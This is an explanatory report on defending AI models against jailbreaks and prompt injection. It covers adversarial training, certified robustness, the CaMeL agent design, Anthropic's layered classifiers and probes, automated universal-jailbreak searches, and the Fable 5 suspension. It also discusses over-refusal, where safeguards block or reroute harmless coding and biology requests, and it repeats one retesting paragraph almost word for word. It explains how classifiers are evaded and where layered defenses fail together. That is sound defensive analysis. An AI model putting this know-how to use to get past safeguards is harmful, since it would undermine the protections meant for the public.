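This standard does not measure how much harder a defense makes an attack. The query counts show this partly. PIGuard raised the median from 13 queries to 46, which is a small obstacle if queries are cheap and nobody is watching. If a provider suspended accounts after 20 suspicious messages, the same attacker would need several accounts, and the defense would be worth more than its success rate suggests. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real service might not reveal. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defense, because they stop some unsophisticated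 attackers.

Another approach is to estimate how much an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents the FAR.AI tests described earlier, estimates that a universal jailbreak costs $24 in Grok 4.5's weakest domain and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But these estimates assume an attacker who combines known techniques at random, so they are a poor guide to what an expert who learns from each refusal would spend.

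### Training against attacks made during training

Some defenses have survived adaptive attacks much better. One is adversarial training with attacks made during the training itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) describes it as two nested problems:

minimize over models: average of [ maximum error over all allowed changes to the picture ]

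For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that most confuses the current model. The model then learns to label that altered picture correctly, and the search starts again against the improved model. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks could learn to recognize those and remain weak against others.

On a standard collection of small photographs, an ordinary model labeled 95 percent of unaltered pictures correctly but almost none of the attacked ones. A model trained by this method correctly labeled 87 percent of unaltered pictures and 46 percent of attacked ones. In 2020, Croce and Hein used a stronger set of attacks on a model trained this way, and it still labeled about 44 percent of the attacked pictures correctly. That small drop after two years of better attacks is good evidence that the defense lasts, although it was never very strong.

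The defense more than doubles the number of errors on ordinary pictures. Training takes roughly eight times as much computing when it uses seven search steps for each picture. The defense protects only against the kinds of change used in training.

The method is harder to apply to language models because the search must run constantly during training, and Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on these models as slow and expensive. A weak search during training may give little protection. Data Sentinel was trained in a contest between attacker and defender, and it failed every time in the retest.

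### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee that no later attack can break. To label a picture, a program adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how large a change to the picture this method can withstand.

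Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. The label cannot change until the two are equal:

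Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

For example, if σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is about 1.16. No change smaller than that can alter the label, however the attacker finds it. But the program estimates the probabilities from a sample of copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

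| Noise (σ) | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at distance 0.5 | Correct and certified at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 percent | 49 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.5 | 57 percent | 46 percent | 37 percent |
| 1 | 44 percent | 38 percent | 33 percent |

An ordinary model of the same type labels about 76 percent correctly. The method also needs a lot of computing, because certifying each picture took 100,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, a sample of that size can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, so the weakest noise certifies nothing at distance 1.

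The guaranteed distances are small. An ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of distance 0.5, spread evenly across those values, alters each by about 0.0013, or a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Text has no equally useful measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and rewriting every word can preserve it.

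### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent's designers can also assume that some malicious text will get through and limit what that text can make the agent do. This resembles the switch to memory-safe languages, which removes something that attacks rely on. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading example, CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the document mentioned in some meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work:

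1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the notes, writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and the colleague's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the name and address. It cannot take any actions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

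Text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. The text could still supply a false address, so the rules might forbid sending a document to anyone who does not already have access to it. The security depends on the software and its rules, so neither model has to recognize an attack.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks on the same office benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and it typically processed nearly three times as much text. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and users may have to approve actions the rules do not settle. The design suits tasks an agent can plan in advance, but it works less well when the next step depends on what the agent reads. It does not address jailbreaks, where the malicious request comes from the user.

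Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where outside text does influence the agent's steps. Five of the researchers helped design CaMeL, so an adaptive test by an independent team would be especially useful.

### Expert time

Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots cannot restrict them as tightly as CaMeL restricts an agent, so they mostly try to make jailbreaks harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known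 jailbreak. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

The Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The 40-fold increase comes from only two systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as progress "between model generations", but the Institute does not identify the systems or present them as successive versions from one company. Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work. This time depends on the team's skill as well as the safeguards, and the Institute's attackers have become more sophisticated. If they improved during those six months, the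 measured times understate how much the safeguards improved.

Protection also varies greatly among recent systems. Davies reports that getting past the protections took about 30 minutes for one provider's model and five hours for another's. For a single model, the experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated on biology, adding layers of defense such as Anthropic's classifiers, and the Institute notes that topics with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. It found much less progress in open-weight models.

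Smarter models are not necessarily much harder to jailbreak. In the Institute's comparison, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that its monitoring system cannot.

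More recent results suggest that experts can still break leading systems within hours, at least for hacking requests. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

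For GPT-5.6 Sol, released later in 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10 percent of tasks in a hacking benchmark, and new safeguards reduced that to zero. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Its experts had inside information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the safety policy and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

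FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model among 1,500 prepared attacks. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the Institute had more information and OpenAI changed the safeguards between its rounds of testing. Still, the contrasting results fit the idea that fixed attacks miss weaknesses that people can find by adapting.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, and it retests the model on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Retesting is worthwhile because attackers can return to old tricks, as the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' model. But the company chose the tests behind the 91.5 percent figure, and the refusal rate does not measure how many hours an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

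OpenAI also ran new automated attacks and retests the model on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Retesting is worthwhile because attackers can return to old tricks, as the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' model. But OpenAI chose the tests behind the 91.5 percent figure, which does not show how many hours an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

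## Layered safety classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has redesigned them since 2025, partly because outside testers kept finding ways past them, and has published test results for several versions. These results are a rare public record of how an AI defense changed over time, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

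### Written rules and two filters

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that these are the most dangerous kind because making a weapon takes many steps, and people without training need reliable help with most of them. Suppose a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it gets detailed answers to ten questions in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, whereas a universal jailbreak would work reliably on most of the questions.

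Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model without safety training writes questions and answers in each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for experts to label real ones. Expert labeling is the main expense in retraining malware detectors.

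The 2025 system had an input classifier, which read the user's message, and an output classifier, which read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. The output classifier could stop an answer partway, so it had to predict from the unfinished text whether the full answer would be harmful.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype classifier system. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and nobody got all ten test questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

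A revised version was much more practical. In an automated test, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent and required 23.7 percent more computing power. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points), an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports was not statistically significant.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

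Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found several universal jailbreaks in the classifiers. The testers had documentation and could see the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers cannot. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of the jailbreaks, because blocking it alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

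### Judging answers together with questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the first system's weakness to its use of separate filters for questions and answers. An answer can look harmless without the question, and a question may look suspicious only once the answer begins.

Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the user's message first, then checks the answer in light of that message every few tokens (words or parts of words). The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But it is larger than the old output classifier, so the new system needed 50 percent more computing than the old one.

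### A cheap first stage

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger one. Let c be the price of the first stage as a fraction of the second stage's price, and f the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Compared with running the second stage on everything,

relative cost = c + f

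The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the two together used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of that total, so reducing its compute could save much more than escalating fewer exchanges.

The two-stage system needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from updating and better optimizing the second stage, rather than from the cascade. The updated second stage by itself needed about three times less computing.

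A cascade also reduces false alarms, because the system refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. But an attacker benefits from the same arrangement, since an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. If the first stage fails to escalate a share m₁ of attacks, and the second stage misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then

share of attacks that get through = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

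If the first stage misses 2 percent of attacks (m₁) and the second misses 5 percent of those escalated to it (m₂), 6.9 percent get through. If the second stage checked everything with the same miss rate, only 5 percent would get through. The cascade therefore saves money but does not add protection. Anthropic limited the additional misses by making the first stage sensitive enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming.

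### Probes inside the model

The final system uses an even cheaper first stage, which relies on calculations that Claude makes anyway. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score z(t) can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

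A single odd token could produce a high score and block a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

average(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. The average gives steady moderate evidence more weight than a single spike. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4. The 8 alone would mean a 99.97 percent probability of harm, but the average is −3.25, which means about 4 percent. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88 percent. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

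Training a probe to judge unfinished answers creates another problem, because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate of harm on that shared, harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^average(t). A position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

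Probes take very little compute to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe checks everything and escalates about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The decision then depends on both scores:

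final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Since the probe uses almost no compute, the relative compute use is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

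Anthropic has to train a new probe for every new model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that this may get easier as models grow. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one. In one family of open-weight models, the lowest error a probe could reach on a test of true and false statements was about

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

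where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size reduces the error by about 14 percent, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labeled examples. The reduction per doubling ranged from 7 to 24 percent across five model families. These tests used fixed sets of examples, so they do not show whether probes on larger models are also harder to fool deliberately.

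### The red-teaming results

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack each system. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty from small counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95 percent range) | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
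|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038 percent |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) | 28 | 0.036 percent |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050 percent |

The vulnerability rate falls from the top of the table to the bottom, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the first-generation system, a gap that large in their favor would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break than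 the first generation, but the table provides little evidence that the final system is safer than the two before it.

The time attackers needed also suggests some improvement. Four jailbreaks got the first-generation system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, and participants reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability in it, which took 30 hours.

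Anthropic changed the contest partway through, which makes the systems harder to compare. For the two-stage and final systems, it raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave participants the old questions and their grading guides, which should have helped them. But it paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions, so participants may have reported fewer of these. Since a jailbreak that answers six of the eight questions is classed as high-risk, the number of high-risk jailbreaks reported could have fallen even if the defense had not improved. The systems also protected different Claude models.

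Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for a first-generation system and 0.05 percent for the final one, a drop of about a third. They also compare the final rate, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison makes the improvement look larger, but the older figure came from 5,000 conversations. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

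The refusal rate can also be high in one field even when the average is low. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced an update for Claude Fable 5, a newer model that hands some biology questions to a less capable one. The update reduced these handovers by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, so the earlier safeguards had probably affected many users with ordinary health and biology questions.

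### Experts and automated attacks

The bounty participants were not the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The five vulnerabilities that participants found, listed in the table, therefore don't show the limit of what a skilled team could do.

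In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) automated the whole search. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's deployed classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under the same conditions. The method took months to develop, but using it to break the classifiers required only about $330 and 660,000 queries. That is more than three times as many queries as all the bounty participants sent to the final system.

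Most attackers would struggle to repeat this attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI also used accounts exempt from bans, and Anthropic would probably close an ordinary account that set off the classifiers so often. The classifiers may therefore still work against the less skilled attackers they were designed for. But UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such a search, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. Anthropic has added defenses against this method.

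Researchers at Anthropic later ran the attack themselves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology questions past the latest deployed classifier, depending on the Claude model. The test used only the classifier to score exchanges and did not include account bans.

### Whether the layers fail independently

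Some layers add protection because an attacker must get past all of them. Claude's training to refuse is one layer, and the classifiers are another. If each misses 5 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.25 percent of attacks will get past both.

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each layer independently misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each layer misses 5 percent of all attacks, but 2.5 percent get past both, ten times the rate predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an older result showing that independently written computer programs can fail on the same cases just because some cases are harder than others.

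Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that the first and second layers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The multiplication rule holds when ρ is zero. In the example above, ρ is about 0.47.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and attacked each one with 100 harmful requests. Attacks on different safeguards often succeeded on the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than those two runs.

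That experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do against all seven safeguards at once. An attacker who tailors a prompt to each layer may end up with seven prompts, none of which gets past every layer. But an attacker can also target the whole system from the start. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combined safeguards directly, and in every comparison precise enough to detect a difference, attacks succeeded more often than the separate measurements predicted.

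One safeguard, a separate classifier, also provided nearly all the protection, so counting layers is a poor way to judge a defense. The classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. When the researchers switched to another kind of attack, the classifier let 19 percent through.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that their probe adds information that a second classifier would not. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. But the attacks were a fixed set, and most or all of them were collected before attackers had a probe to beat. The probe also learned from labels produced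 by another Anthropic classifier, so mistakes in those labels could affect both layers.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. However, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts that the attack had optimized against it. That probe read a single layer of an old model, so Anthropic's may be harder to fool.

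Google DeepMind's experience with probes for its Gemini models is closer to Anthropic's situation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe combined with a language model detected hacking requests slightly better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Probes did badly on kinds of input missing from their training. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99 percent of attacks in very long ones, while a better design missed 3 percent. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42 percent of prompts that an AI model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent. They conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

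### What attackers lose

Researchers measure the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's normal accuracy that the attacker loses:

loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of the kind that had defeated the first-generation classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32 percent with one jailbreak and 49 percent with the other, relative drops of 56 and 34 percent. Such drops would be a serious problem for an attacker who wants reliable instructions, but the gap between them suggests that attackers could look for jailbreaks that reduce the model's accuracy less.

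Researchers have disagreed about whether better models reduce the loss. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91 percent and that more capable models did no better. Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology, tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, when Opus was allowed to reason at length. The earlier study used older models and took most of its attacks from academic papers, whereas most of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards.

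An average over 28 jailbreaks is an imperfect measure of security because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Some of the jailbreaks that often got past still reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The UK Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent, and versions of it that were better at fooling the classifier did no more damage to the answers.

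The performance loss from jailbreaks shrinks whenever a company releases a more capable model, even if attackers do nothing new, whereas fitness costs can hold back resistant insects for years. Like FAR.AI's researchers, Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this loss in safety cases, the arguments companies make that a model is safe enough to release. The loss may last longer for complicated work. It was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the model's performance as an agent by 40 percent on average.

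## Claude Fable 5 and repair after a bypass

When someone finds a jailbreak in a deployed model, the company usually has to repair its safeguards while customers and attackers keep sending requests. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 instead left everyone without access to the model for almost three weeks.

### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It considered the underlying model too dangerous to offer to everyone without safeguards, and gave only selected organizations a less restricted version, Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about a subject such as hacking or biology, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

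On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

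The order came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but the Center for AI Safety gives a plausible argument for it. Anthropic had decided that the model was too risky to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version might pose much the same risk.

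Anthropic replied the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

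Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests that support part of this reply. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because a test on easy flaws can't show whether the method would also have unlocked help with difficult ones. Anthropic maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work.

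The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

### A 99 percent block rate

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

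The 99 percent figure suggests that people who copy Amazon's technique will usually fail. Like other tests on known attacks, it is much less informative about people who change the technique. The classifier may catch many variants too, but Anthropic did not publish a block rate for them.

Suppose the classifier misses 1 percent of exact copies and 10 percent of reworded versions. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts with reworded versions would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success, and the 99 percent figure would still be correct. With exact copies, the attacker would need 69 independent attempts for an even chance. In practice, a classifier tends to give identical text the same score, so sending the same text again may not help at all, which gives attackers a reason to try variants.

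Anthropic also relies on what it calls a safety margin, which means its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 100, and clearly harmful requests score at least 80. If it blocks everything from 80 up, a jailbreak may only need to lower a harmful request's score by a few points. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the jailbreak has to lower the score by more than 30, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

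Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model. It regards Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak, one that unlocked something inside that margin but not the requests the classifiers are mainly meant to block.

### Rapid response

Rapid response is a method for retraining a filter after a new jailbreak appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* because attackers kept breaking new defenses, some within hours of release. The defender collects an example of the jailbreak, has a language model generate many similar ones, and retrains the filter to block them all.

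Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three AI models, each with a filter that checked the user's message. They gave the defense one successful example of each strategy, and a language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate each example with other harmful requests. Retraining the filter on the results reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent for the same strategies and by 93.6 percent for variants that were not in the training data. Retraining hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests.

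When the researchers retrained the filter on only the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average across both tests. Adding the generated examples reduced that to about 1.3 percent. They also tried blocking text patterns, much as antivirus programs use signatures. This worked well against the original strategies but lost more of its effect against variants.

Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, so the test did not include attackers who studied the repaired filter for weak points. They warn that people who know how the method works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

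A later study, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent. Retraining a detector every week, with its own predictions as labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. This worked as well as retraining with human labels.

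This result is surprising, because malware detectors got worse when Minnei and colleagues let them label their own training data. Piet and colleagues attribute their success to how slowly universal jailbreaks changed. Each week's new jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly. The method fails against completely new kinds of attack.

To find new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues also tested whether suspicious text could make a model answer other questions they knew were harmful. This test caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed, but it missed more jailbreaks overall. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it, so their results are better evidence about gradual change than about deliberate adaptation.

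### Finding and ranking new jailbreaks

A company can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. After the Fable 5 suspension, it invited security researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic also has Claude judge the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that since June this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

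Some jailbreaks need faster repairs than others. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common way to rate them. Its draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

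The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right about it. An agreed scale might have helped Anthropic and the government compare their views of the risk before the suspension, though they could still have disagreed about the score.

The value of repairs also depends on how quickly attackers find the next jailbreak. Let S be the time an attacker needs to find a new one after each repair, and T the time the defender needs to notice and block it. If this cycle repeats, then

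share of time with a working jailbreak = T / (S + T)

| Time to notice and repair | If a new search takes 30 days | If a new search takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 percent | 33 percent |
| 7 days | 19 percent | 78 percent |

This is optimistic for the defender, because an attacker may keep several jailbreaks in reserve or use one so rarely that nobody notices it.

Automated searches can already be very fast. On October 19, Anthropic reported on a system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human bounty submission on all eight test questions for each of three generations of classifiers. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty programs had run for weeks to months. Outsiders would probably be slower, since Anthropic knows its own classifiers and can't lose its accounts. Anthropic can also use such a system to find and repair weaknesses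 before attackers discover them.

Even a quick repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause great harm. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the company then has time to intervene.

### The effect on legitimate users

Anthropic's June repair made Fable 5 less useful for some legitimate work. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the system sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when this happened but did not publish how much the rate had increased.

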